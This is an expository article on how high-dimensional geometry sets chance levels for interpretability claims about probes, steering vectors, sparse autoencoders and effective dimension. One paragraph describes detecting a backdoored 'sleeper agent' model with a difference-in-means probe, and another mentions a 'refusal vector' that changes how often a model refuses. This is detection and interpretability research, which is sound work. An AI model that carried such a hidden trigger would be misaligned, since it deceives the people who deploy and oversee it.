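# High-Dimensional Geometry and What It Does to Interpretability Claims

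## Directions in activation space and the claims made about them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network has learned and how it produces its output, by studying the numbers inside it as well as its behaviour. Much of its vocabulary comes from geometry. Researchers write that a language model has a "truth direction", that two concepts are orthogonal, or that adding a certain vector halfway through the computation makes the model refuse a request. These claims treat the network's internal state as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the evidence for them is usually an angle, a length or a distance in that space. Intuitions about angles formed in two or three dimensions often fail in thousands, and a measurement that looks striking can be what random vectors would have given.

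### Activations and how to compare them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). It looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which changes them. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. The length of this list, d, is the model's width, typically a few thousand. An activation is therefore a vector in d-dimensional space, which can be pictured as a point or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

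Most current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through one running vector per token, the *residual stream*. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both blocks read the stream and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that, ignoring normalisation, the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier blocks have added. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, gives the example of "bank", which starts from the same row of the embedding table in "central bank" and "river bank" but can end up at different points because the layers add information from the surrounding words.

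Two vectors can be compared using their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. For x = (2, 1, 2) and y = (2, 2, 1), it is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself, which is 3 for both x and y. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Here it is 8/9, or about 0.89, and the angle is about 27 degrees. If y is instead (1, 2, −2), the cosine is 0 and the vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal. Exact zeros are rare in measured data, so researchers call vectors *near-orthogonal* when their cosine is within a stated tolerance of 0.

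Researchers look for directions because single entries of an activation vector often have no clear meaning. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that single neurons in large language models rarely match a clean property of the input, and that many respond to several unrelated ones. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect a match. They argue, for word vectors, that one can apply an invertible matrix to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that read them without changing what the model computes, even though every coordinate then means something else.

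The same argument applies to angles, because a change of coordinates that preserves every readout can still change the cosine between two vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that the usual claims about linear features do not require an inner product. Researchers use cosines in the evidence they offer for those claims.

### Features as directions

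A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "this text is a question". Researchers have not settled on a definition. Elhage and colleagues consider several and lean towards defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Barez and colleagues require that a feature also have a causal effect on behaviour.

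The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that models represent features as directions, so that an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here h is the activation, zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current text, and aᵢ is the feature's *representation vector*, which is added to the activation in proportion to that strength. For a French question about dogs, the strengths of "French", "question" and "dogs" would be large and nearly all the others zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that the strengths can depend on the text in nonlinear ways. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to tend to use this format because a layer begins by taking inner products, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

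The idea is older than transformers. Earlier models assigned one fixed vector to each word, and *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) reported that simple relations between words appeared as constant offsets between their vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". This is what should happen on the linear picture, because the operation changes the gender and leaves royalty unchanged.

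*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) shows that the test behind the famous example "king − man + woman ≈ queen" is weaker than it looks. The standard procedure removes the three input words from the list of possible answers. If they stay in, the nearest vector is usually one of them, most often the starting word, here "king". Much of the apparent success comes from the starting word and the right answer already being similar.

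Parallel offsets can also mislead. If country names occupy one region of the space and capitals another, the step from France to Beijing points roughly the same way as the step from China to Paris, even though neither pair matches a country with its capital. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets of correctly matched pairs with those of shuffled pairs. In several standard sets of word vectors, the offsets of the correct pairs were more closely parallel, so the regularity is real, but the original test could not have established it.

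Since then the hypothesis has become a common premise. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, which says that all features are directions, from a weak one, which says that some are. Models such as GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B provide a counterexample to the strong version, because they arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee and colleagues want every such claim to name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the dataset, and to state whether it concerns what one can read from an activation or what the model uses.

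In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to track far more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

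Superposition causes *interference*, in which other active features distort the reading of a given feature. Suppose h = au + bv, where u and v have length 1. The inner product of u with h is a + b(u·v), so the reading of a is off by b(u·v) unless u and v are perpendicular. If the cosine between them is 0.1 and b = 1, the error is 0.1. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several unrelated properties even though there were enough neurons for each property to have its own.

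### Tools for finding and using directions

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations from one layer, each with a label such as "true" or "false". Training produces a *probe vector* and a threshold. The inner product of the probe vector with a new activation gives a score for the property. Results depend heavily on how the researcher words the property. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, where probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. A probe vector may also point in a different direction from the feature's representation vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly as separate requirements.

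*Difference in means* needs no training. It takes two sets of activations, one from examples with a property and one from examples without it, and subtracts the average of the second from the average of the first. The resulting vector can be used to detect the property or added to the model's activations.

A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to activations during a run to change the model's behaviour. They replace the current activation h with h + αv, where v is the vector and α is its strength, and the network continues from there. A well-known example is the "refusal vector", which is the average activation on requests that a model should refuse minus the average on requests it should comply with. Adding or removing this vector strongly changes how often the model refuses. Yao and colleagues note that the vector's length affects the result of adding it, while only its direction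 matters when removing it.

Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to look for features without labelled data. It is a second, smaller network that converts an activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all zero, then approximates the activation as a sum of vectors from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalises the reconstruction error and, in the standard design, the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary usually holds several times as many vectors as the activation has dimensions. Researchers then read the texts on which each vector is active and try to name it.

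### Five claims and their chance levels

Researchers use measurements from these tools to support a few recurring claims. Evaluating each claim requires a *chance level*, the value the measurement takes when the directions, labels or weights are random.

| Claim | What the researcher measures | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "These concepts are orthogonal" | Cosines between concept vectors | Cosines between random vectors |
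| "This many features fit" | Interference among feature directions | Interference among random directions |
| "This direction encodes truth" | How well scores separate true from false statements | The same probe trained on random labels, or a random direction |
| "These two dictionaries agree" | The best match in one dictionary for each vector in the other | Best matches between random dictionaries |
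| "Adding this vector causes the behaviour" | Change in the output | Change after adding a random vector of the same length |

Whether a cosine of 0.1 is evidence that two vectors are related depends on how random vectors in the same space are distributed. In three dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. 90% of pairs have a cosine larger than 0.1 in absolute value, so a measured value of 0.1 is negligible. In 4,096 dimensions, if the vectors are *isotropic* (spread equally in all directions), random cosines still average 0, but their typical size shrinks as 1/√d, to 1/64 or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is then 6.4 standard deviations from the mean, and a random pair reaches it less than once in a billion draws. The two vectors are almost certainly related, but only weakly, since projecting one onto the other keeps 1% of its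 squared length.

If the vectors for "French" and "question" have a cosine of 0.01 in 4,096 dimensions, they are about as perpendicular as two random vectors, so the cosine is not evidence that training made the two concepts orthogonal. The claim that many features fit in activation space is weak for a similar reason. Svozil stresses that the geometry allows an enormous number of nearly orthogonal directions, but this does not prove that a trained model uses them.

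The standard deviation of 1/64 holds only if the vectors vary equally along all 4,096 directions. If they varied along only 100 of them, it would be 0.1, and the same cosine would be ordinary.

A probe for a truth direction should be compared with one trained on random labels. Barez and colleagues describe the standard form of this comparison, the control task, which trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. Comparing the direction with a random one is also useful. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. A difference-in-means vector, computed from a few prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%,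 where guessing gives 50%. The experimenters' explanation was that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. The vector therefore works as a detector, but this is little evidence that it captures the model's awareness of danger.

Comparing two dictionaries involves searching one for the closest match to each feature in the other, and a larger search finds closer matches by chance. For one random vector in 4,096 dimensions, the best match among 65,536 other random vectors has a cosine of about 0.07, more than four times the typical value for a single pair. Agreement between dictionaries has to be judged against that higher figure. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than 50% of features stay the same when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point, although frequent and semantically clear features tend to recur.

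Many steering vectors might disturb the output if they are large enough. If the chosen vector changes the behaviour and a random vector of the same length does not, the direction matters. Even then, the chosen vector may act on several features at once or produce the behaviour through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

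## How lengths, angles and projections behave in thousands of dimensions

A chance level depends on what "random" means. The standard model is a vector g whose d entries are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The probability density of g depends only on its length, so all directions are equally likely. Dividing g by its length gives a random unit vector, equally likely to lie anywhere on the sphere of radius 1. The behaviour of lengths, angles and distances follows from this symmetry and from the fact that a sum of many independent terms varies little compared with its size. A convenient value of d for examples is 4,096, the width that *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists for the language models LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

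### Lengths

The squared length of g is the sum of its squared entries. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, and the variances of independent terms add, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). At d = 4,096, the squared length is 4,096 ± 90.5. Taking the square root halves the relative spread, so the length is about 64 ± 0.7.

A standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions typically has length close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 for almost any d. In three dimensions the average length is 1.6, and one vector is often twice as long as another. In 4,096 dimensions the same spread is only about 1% of the length.

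Large deviations are correspondingly rare. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Theorem* (Martinsson, 2016) gives a standard upper bound of exp(−d(ε² − ε³)/4) on the chance that the squared length exceeds its mean by a fraction ε. At ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096, the bound is 1 in 10,000, while the true chance is about 6 in a million.

Almost all the samples land in a thin shell at distance 64 from the origin. The probability density is highest at the origin, but there is very little volume near it. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the dth power of its radius, so in 4,096 dimensions a ball with 99% of the radius of another has about 10⁻¹⁸ of its volume.

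This is an example of *concentration of measure*, the tendency of well-behaved functions of many independent coordinates to be almost constant. A function is well-behaved if, for instance, moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than that distance. For any such function of a Gaussian vector, in any dimension, the probability that the value is more than t from its mean is at most 2exp(−t²/2). Length satisfies this condition, so its fluctuations stay the same size while its mean grows as √d.

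### Angles

Let u be a fixed unit vector and x a random one. Rotating the space so that u points along the first axis does not change the distribution of x, and the cosine between them is then the first coordinate of x. Its mean is 0, because x and −x are equally likely. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 1/64 or 0.016 at d = 4,096. A random pair is then typically within about 1° of perpendicular. Luisto describes 1/√d as the expected cosine, but it is the cosine's typical size, since the expected value is 0.

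Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution. The density of the cosine c is proportional to

(1 − c²)^((d−3)/2)

The formula has a geometric explanation. The points on the sphere whose cosine with u is c form a slice, which is itself a sphere of radius √(1 − c²) in one dimension fewer. The slice's size is proportional to a power of its radius, and that power grows with d. In three dimensions the exponent in the density is 0, so all cosines are equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions it is 2,046.5, and the density at c = 0.1 is about a billionth of the density at c = 0. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator perpendicular to u, for any u. The curves that Cai and colleagues plot already look close to normal in five dimensions, so for large d the cosine can be treated as approximately normal with standard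 deviation 1/√d.

A simple bound on the tail is

P(|cosine| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−dε²/2)

At ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096, the bound is about 2.5 in a billion. This is loose, since the exact density gives about 0.14 in a billion. For the same ε in three dimensions, the bound is 1.97, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

Because d multiplies ε² in the exponent, a modest change in width makes a large difference to how often random pairs exceed a given cosine. In GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, about 1 random pair in 180 has a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1, so finding one after checking a few hundred pairs is not unusual.

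### The largest of many

Suppose a researcher compares a fixed vector with m random ones and keeps the best match. The chance that at least one cosine exceeds t is no larger than the sum of the individual chances, which is at most m·exp(−dt²/2). This argument, the *union bound*, says something only when the sum is below 1, which happens once t passes

√(2 ln m / d)

The best match is usually slightly below this value. With m = 65,536 and d = 4,096, the formula gives 0.074, while the median best match is about 0.066. The chance level rises slowly with m because the formula depends on the logarithm of m. Searching a thousand times as many vectors raises the formula's value only to 0.094.

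Finding the closest pair in a set is a larger search, because n vectors form about n²/2 pairs. Cai and colleagues show that the largest cosine among n random vectors in d dimensions is about √(4 ln n / d). A set of 65,536 vectors contains 2.1 billion pairs, and in 4,096 dimensions the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.1. That value would be extraordinary for one pair chosen in advance, but it is normal for the closest pair in a set this large. The effect is much stronger in low dimensions. Among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions, the closest pair can have a cosine of about 0.6.

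The chance level rises again if the researcher can combine several vectors. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) studies the best correlation between a pure noise variable and any weighted sum of s variables picked from a large pool of m. In the isotropic case, the square of that correlation, multiplied by the dimension d, behaves like the sum of the s largest values among m squared standard normal draws. For s = 10, m = 65,536 and d = 4,096, the best combination reaches a cosine of about 0.2, compared with 0.07 for the best single vector. An approximation of a concept vector by ten dictionary vectors therefore needs a cosine above 0.2 to count as evidence of any relation.

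Fan and colleagues illustrate the problem with genetic data, where the number of people corresponds to d. They tried to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method chose 25 of these, and a regression on the 25 gave predictions that correlated 0.92 with the real values. But with only 90 people, a regression of pure noise on 25 random variables typically gives a correlation of about 0.53, even without selection. Picking the best 25 out of 47,292 raises the chance level much further, and Fan and colleagues say the 0.92 should be compared with that higher level.

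### Subspaces

Some claims are about a subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of k chosen directions. For example, the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small needs two dimensions. The natural measurement is how much of a vector remains after *projection*, which replaces the vector with the nearest point in the subspace.

Projecting a random unit vector in d dimensions onto a fixed k-dimensional subspace is equivalent, after a rotation, to keeping its first k coordinates. Each squared coordinate averages 1/d, so the projection keeps a fraction k/d of the squared length on average. With k = 100 and d = 4,096, this is 2.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The cosine between the vector and its projection is about √(k/d), or 0.16. That is ten times the typical cosine with a single random direction, because the projection lies along the direction in the subspace closest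 to the vector.

Comparing two subspaces gives still more freedom, because we can choose a vector from each. The first *principal angle* is the angle between the two unit vectors, one from each subspace, that have the largest cosine. The next comes from the best pair perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are k angles. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of these angles average k/d. To show this, we choose k perpendicular unit vectors in each subspace and put the cosines between the two sets in a k × k table. The squared entries have the same sum as the squared cosines of the principal angles. Each of the k² entries has a mean square of 1/d, so the sum averages k²/d, and dividing by k gives k/d.

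The closest pair of directions is much closer than this average suggests. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections*, derives the distribution of all the principal angles in the limit where d grows and k/d stays fixed. For two subspaces of equal size, at most half as large as the whole space, the squared cosines spread from 0 up to 4(k/d)(1 − k/d). The upper end corresponds to a cosine of

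2√((k/d)(1 − k/d))

which is 0.31 for k = 100 and d = 4,096. The factor of 2 comes from choosing the best vector on both sides. The k × k table behaves roughly like a table of independent random numbers of size 1/√d, and a standard result of random matrix theory says that the largest cosine obtainable from such a table is about 2√(k/d).

Aubrun's theorem describes the angles as a group, so it doesn't rule out one unusually small angle. In an appendix, *Spectral Discovery of Jointly Smooth Features for Multimodal Data* (2020) applies an earlier limit theorem to the smallest angle and finds that its squared cosine, the largest of the group, concentrates near the same value, with fluctuations that shrink as the dimensions grow.

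Two unrelated 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by 2.4% on average, but the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, has a cosine of 0.31. A paper that reports only the closest pair makes unrelated subspaces look related. For 400-dimensional subspaces, the closest pair has a cosine of 0.59. For 2,048-dimensional subspaces, which are half the size of the full space, the cosine is close to 1, and Aubrun shows that the principal angles are spread evenly between 0° and 90°. Any two subspaces larger than half the space must share at least one direction.

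The following values are for random isotropic vectors at three widths that Luisto lists: 768 (GPT-2 small), 4,096 (LLaMA-2 7B) and 12,288 (GPT-3).

| | d = 768 | d = 4,096 | d = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a Gaussian vector | 27.7 ± 0.7 | 64.0 ± 0.7 | 110.9 ± 0.7 |
| Typical size of a cosine | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Chance that a cosine is beyond ±0.1 | 1 in 180 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻²⁸ |
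| Best match among 65,536 vectors (formula) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Closest directions in two 100-dimensional subspaces | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Since a random projection keeps a nearly constant share of a vector's squared length, it can shrink a set of points to fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. The *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* makes this precise. In the version that Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove, one starts with any n points in a space of any dimension D and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If

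k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

then there is a map into k dimensions that changes every squared distance between two of the points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The original dimension D does not appear in the condition.

The proof picks a k-dimensional subspace at random, projects all the points onto it and multiplies the results by √(D/k) to make up for the lost length. For one pair of points, the vector between them keeps the right squared length on average. Dasgupta and Gupta bound the chance that it comes out too long by more than the tolerance, and the chance that it comes out too short. With k as large as the formula requires, each is at most 1/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so by the union bound the chance that any pair fails is at most

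n(n − 1)/2 × 2/n² = 1 − 1/n

This leaves a chance of at least 1/n that every pair succeeds at once, so a suitable projection must exist, and repeated random attempts will find one.

For a million points and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 11,800 dimensions, more than the width of most models on Luisto's list. Here ε limits the error in squared distances, so the distances themselves stay within about 5%. If a 10% error in the distances is acceptable, ε can be about 0.19 and the requirement falls to roughly 3,500 dimensions.

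These figures are sufficient but may not be necessary. *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2010) reduces the required dimension by at least 13%, and by up to 30% in some cases. Luisto collects valid versions of the lemma with constants from 8 to 200 in front of ln n/ε². The logarithm and the ε² matter more than the constant. *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) gives about 4 ln(1/δ)/ε² dimensions for preserving the length of one vector with failure probability δ. A million points have 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so δ has to be about 10⁻¹², which again gives about 11,000 dimensions at ε = 0.1. A theorem by Noga Alon, cited by Dasgupta and Gupta, leaves little room for a much better general result. It shows that some sets of n points need at least on the order of ln n/(ε² ln(1/ε)) dimensions.

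The lemma guarantees that a random projection approximately preserves the distances within one finite set of points, provided the projection is chosen independently of that set. It does not cover every vector in the space, although people sometimes cite it as if it showed that high-dimensional data can always be compressed safely. A projection from 10,000 dimensions to 4,000 sends a 6,000-dimensional subspace to zero, so anyone who knows the projection can easily find a direction that it erases. A feature that researchers look for only after projecting could lie along such a direction.

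The lemma also does not preserve small cosines well. The identity 2x·y = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − ‖x − y‖² gives an inner product from two squared lengths and a squared distance, but the errors in these three terms add. Luisto and Svozil both show that, in the worst case, two perpendicular vectors can end up with a cosine as large as 2ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.22 at ε = 0.1. The typical cosine after a random projection to k dimensions is about 1/√k.

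At the widths of many real models, the lemma's guarantee is weak. With k = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the Dasgupta–Gupta formula covers only 118 points. But any 118 points span at most 117 dimensions, so one can copy them exactly into 4,096 dimensions. At this tolerance, the formula covers more points than exact copying only when k exceeds about 7,700. Luisto runs into the same problem when using the lemma to construct nearly perpendicular vectors. In 768 dimensions, with a tolerance of about one third, the lemma guarantees only 13 such vectors, although 768 exactly perpendicular ones exist. High-dimensional spaces have room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, but the lemma is a poor way to count them at these widths. Garg and colleagues call it only suggestive about how many features a model can store.

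### Distances between random points

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2(1 − c), where c is their cosine. For random vectors in high dimensions, c is nearly always close to 0, so the distance is close to √2. At d = 4,096 it is 1.414 ± 0.011. The difference of two standard Gaussian vectors has entries with variance 2, so the distance between them is about √(2d), or 90.5 ± 1 in the same dimension.

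As a result, knowing that a point is the nearest tells us much less about how close it is relative to the others. Among a million random unit vectors in three dimensions, the nearest to another random unit vector is typically about 0.002 away and the farthest almost 2, about a thousand times as far. In 4,096 dimensions, the nearest is about 1.36 away and the farthest about 1.47, only 8% farther.

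Distances can also obscure a difference between two groups that is clear along a single direction. Suppose two groups of activations are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and their means are 5 apart. Two points from the same group are typically 90.5 apart and two points from different groups 90.6, a difference much smaller than the distances' standard deviation of about 1. But projecting the points onto the line through the two means separates the groups by five standard deviations, which is enough to classify more than 99% of points correctly. Distance obscures this separation because it includes the noise from all 4,096 directions. A probe can therefore succeed on data in which nearest neighbours show almost no grouping.

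### Why a new point falls outside the old ones

The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those points as corners. In low dimensions, a new sample usually lands inside the hull of a few dozen earlier samples from the same distribution, but in high dimensions it almost never does.

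Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions lie near a shell of radius 64, but the midpoint of two of them has a length of about 45. An equal-weight average of more vectors is even shorter.

We can prove this with inner products. Let x be the new point and x₁, …, xₙ the earlier ones. If x is in the hull, it is a weighted average of the earlier points, so at least one xᵢ must satisfy x·xᵢ ≥ x·x. Here x·x is about 4,096, while x·xᵢ has mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the length of x, about 64, so x·xᵢ would have to be about 64 standard deviations above its mean. Averaged over all possible lengths of x, the chance of this is at most 2^(−d/2) for each earlier point, so the chance that x lies in the hull is at most n/2^(d/2). For a million earlier points in 4,096 dimensions, this is less than 1 in 10⁶¹⁰.

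*On the Expected Number of Facets for the Convex Hull of Samples* (Zhao, Tong and Huang, 2024) calculates how many samples are enough for a new one to fall inside their convex hull. For heavy-tailed distributions, this number grows exponentially with the dimension d. For Gaussian samples, it grows faster than any exponential cᵈ but more slowly than exp(d²). The true thresholds may be lower, but these sufficient numbers are far larger than any real dataset.

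The effect also appears in real activations. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) passed ImageNet photographs through ResNet-18, an image classifier that represents each picture as 512 numbers. They kept a random selection of those numbers and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of about a million training images. The share was 90% when they kept 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

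Data that depend on only a few underlying variables, as real data often do, can still need exponentially many samples to keep new points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with artificial points on a one-dimensional curve that bends through d dimensions, where the number of samples needed rose exponentially with d. When they instead placed the points in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it did not change the number needed. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data.

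Researchers often call a prediction inside the convex hull of the training data interpolation and one outside it extrapolation, and expect models to do worse at extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues argue that the distinction, defined this way, is a poor indicator of performance because successful models almost always work outside the hull. For the same reason, an activation outside the hull of earlier activations is no evidence that the input was unusual or that someone tampered with the model.

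### Isotropy

The formulas for random vectors and subspaces assume isotropy, except for the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which holds for any fixed set of points because the randomness comes from the projection.

The cosine law holds as long as one of the two vectors is isotropic. If a researcher draws random directions uniformly and compares them with a concept vector from a trained model, the standard deviation of the cosine is exactly 1/√d, however unusual the concept vector is. The law can fail when both vectors come from the model, because both may tend to point in the same directions. For example, replacing every entry of two independent Gaussian vectors with its absolute value leaves the vectors independent, but in high dimensions their cosine is then close to 2/π, or 0.64. Luisto measured the token embeddings of 13 language models and found a positive average cosine in all of them,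 from 0.02 to 0.53. In GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, the average was 0.31, almost ten standard deviations from 0 under the isotropic law.

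## Why real activations do not fill their space evenly

Activations in trained models usually share a large average vector, so they all point partly the same way. They also vary much more along some directions than others. Researchers call both properties *anisotropy*, although either can occur without the other. If a round cloud of points lies far from the origin, any two of its points have a cosine close to 1, even though the cloud varies equally in all directions. A cloud centred on the origin can have an average cosine of 0 even when nearly all its variance lies along one line. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore separates the average cosine from the score proposed in *IsoScore* (2021), which depends only on how evenly the variance spreads across dimensions.

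### Cosines when the variance is uneven

Let x and y be two independent activations with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. We can rotate the space so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The new axes are the *principal components*, and the variances along them, λ₁, λ₂, …, are the eigenvalues of Σ. Their sum is the total variance, written tr Σ.

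In these coordinates the inner product x·y is a sum of d uncorrelated terms xᵢyᵢ, each with mean 0 and variance λᵢ². The variance of x·y is therefore the sum of the squared eigenvalues, written tr(Σ²). The squared length of each vector averages tr Σ. If the lengths vary little, dividing by both of them amounts to dividing by tr Σ, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation

√tr(Σ²) / tr Σ = 1/√D, where D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

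D is the *effective dimension*, or participation ratio. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, D = k. *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (Smith, Ortmann and colleagues, 2023) derives this law and shows that the spread of the cosine is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. For centred data, the chance level therefore cannot fall below the isotropic value 1/√d. The approximation holds only when many directions contribute. When one eigenvalue dominates, the vectors' lengths vary a lot and the cosines are far from normally distributed, so it is safer to simulate them.

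Suppose a model has width 4,096 but its activations have an effective dimension of 50, and a researcher finds a cosine of 0.3 between two of them. Under the isotropic formula, this is 19 standard deviations from 0. The correct standard deviation is 0.14, so 0.3 is about 2 standard deviations from 0, and roughly one unrelated pair in 30 has a cosine at least that far away.

| Effective dimension | Typical size of a chance cosine | A cosine of 0.3, in standard deviations |
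|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 8.3 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 19.2 |

The effect is larger for searches. If the activations vary equally along 50 directions, the best match for one vector among 65,536 unrelated ones has a cosine of about 0.56, compared with 0.07 in the isotropic case.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) still uses the isotropic formula as a significance test. For text embeddings with 768 dimensions, it sets the threshold at three standard deviations, or 0.108. If the embeddings' effective dimension were 50, the threshold would have to be 0.42.

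The typical cosine between a fixed vector, such as a probe vector, and a centred activation is the square root of the share of the variance along that vector. A direction that holds 10% of the variance therefore has a typical cosine of 0.32 with activations of every kind.

### Effective dimension in trained models

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) trained models of the GPT-2 small type, with 12 layers and a width of 768, and measured D for the residual stream at each layer. D fell to roughly 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. The chance level for a cosine between centred activations is therefore about 0.3 in the middle and 0.12 at the end, rather than the 0.036 that the width suggests.

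The figure also changes within a layer. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that at the bottleneck layer of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, attention raised the effective rank, a related measure, by 5.4% on average, while the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. Two models of the same width can differ as well. *DOTResize* (2025) reports that many early layers of Mistral-7B need far fewer principal components to cover 99% of the variance than those of Llama-3.1-8B, though both models are 4,096 wide.

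These measures can give very different values for the same activations. If one direction holds half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, D is 4, while the count for 99% of the variance is about 4,000. A third measure, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, gives 128. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that D never exceeds the entropy measure. Only D belongs in the formula for cosines, so readers can't calculate the chance level from a paper that reports only another kind of "effective rank".

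An estimate of D can be too low if the mean isn't subtracted first. If the mean's squared length equals the total variance, the mean's direction accounts for at least half of the activations' average squared length, and the estimate can't exceed 4 however evenly the activations spread around the mean. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres its embeddings for this reason. Using too few activations also lowers the estimate. A formula in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) implies that, for n activations of similar length with every coordinate recorded, 1/D comes out too large by about 1/n. If the true D is 50, a sample of 100 activations gives an estimate of about 33, and a sample of 1,000 gives about 48.

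### A shared mean

Now let the activations have mean μ. The inner product of two independent activations averages ‖μ‖², and their squared lengths average ‖μ‖² + tr Σ. The average cosine is therefore about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

If the mean activation vector has the same length as the typical deviation from it, unrelated activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.5, and adding dimensions does not reduce this average.

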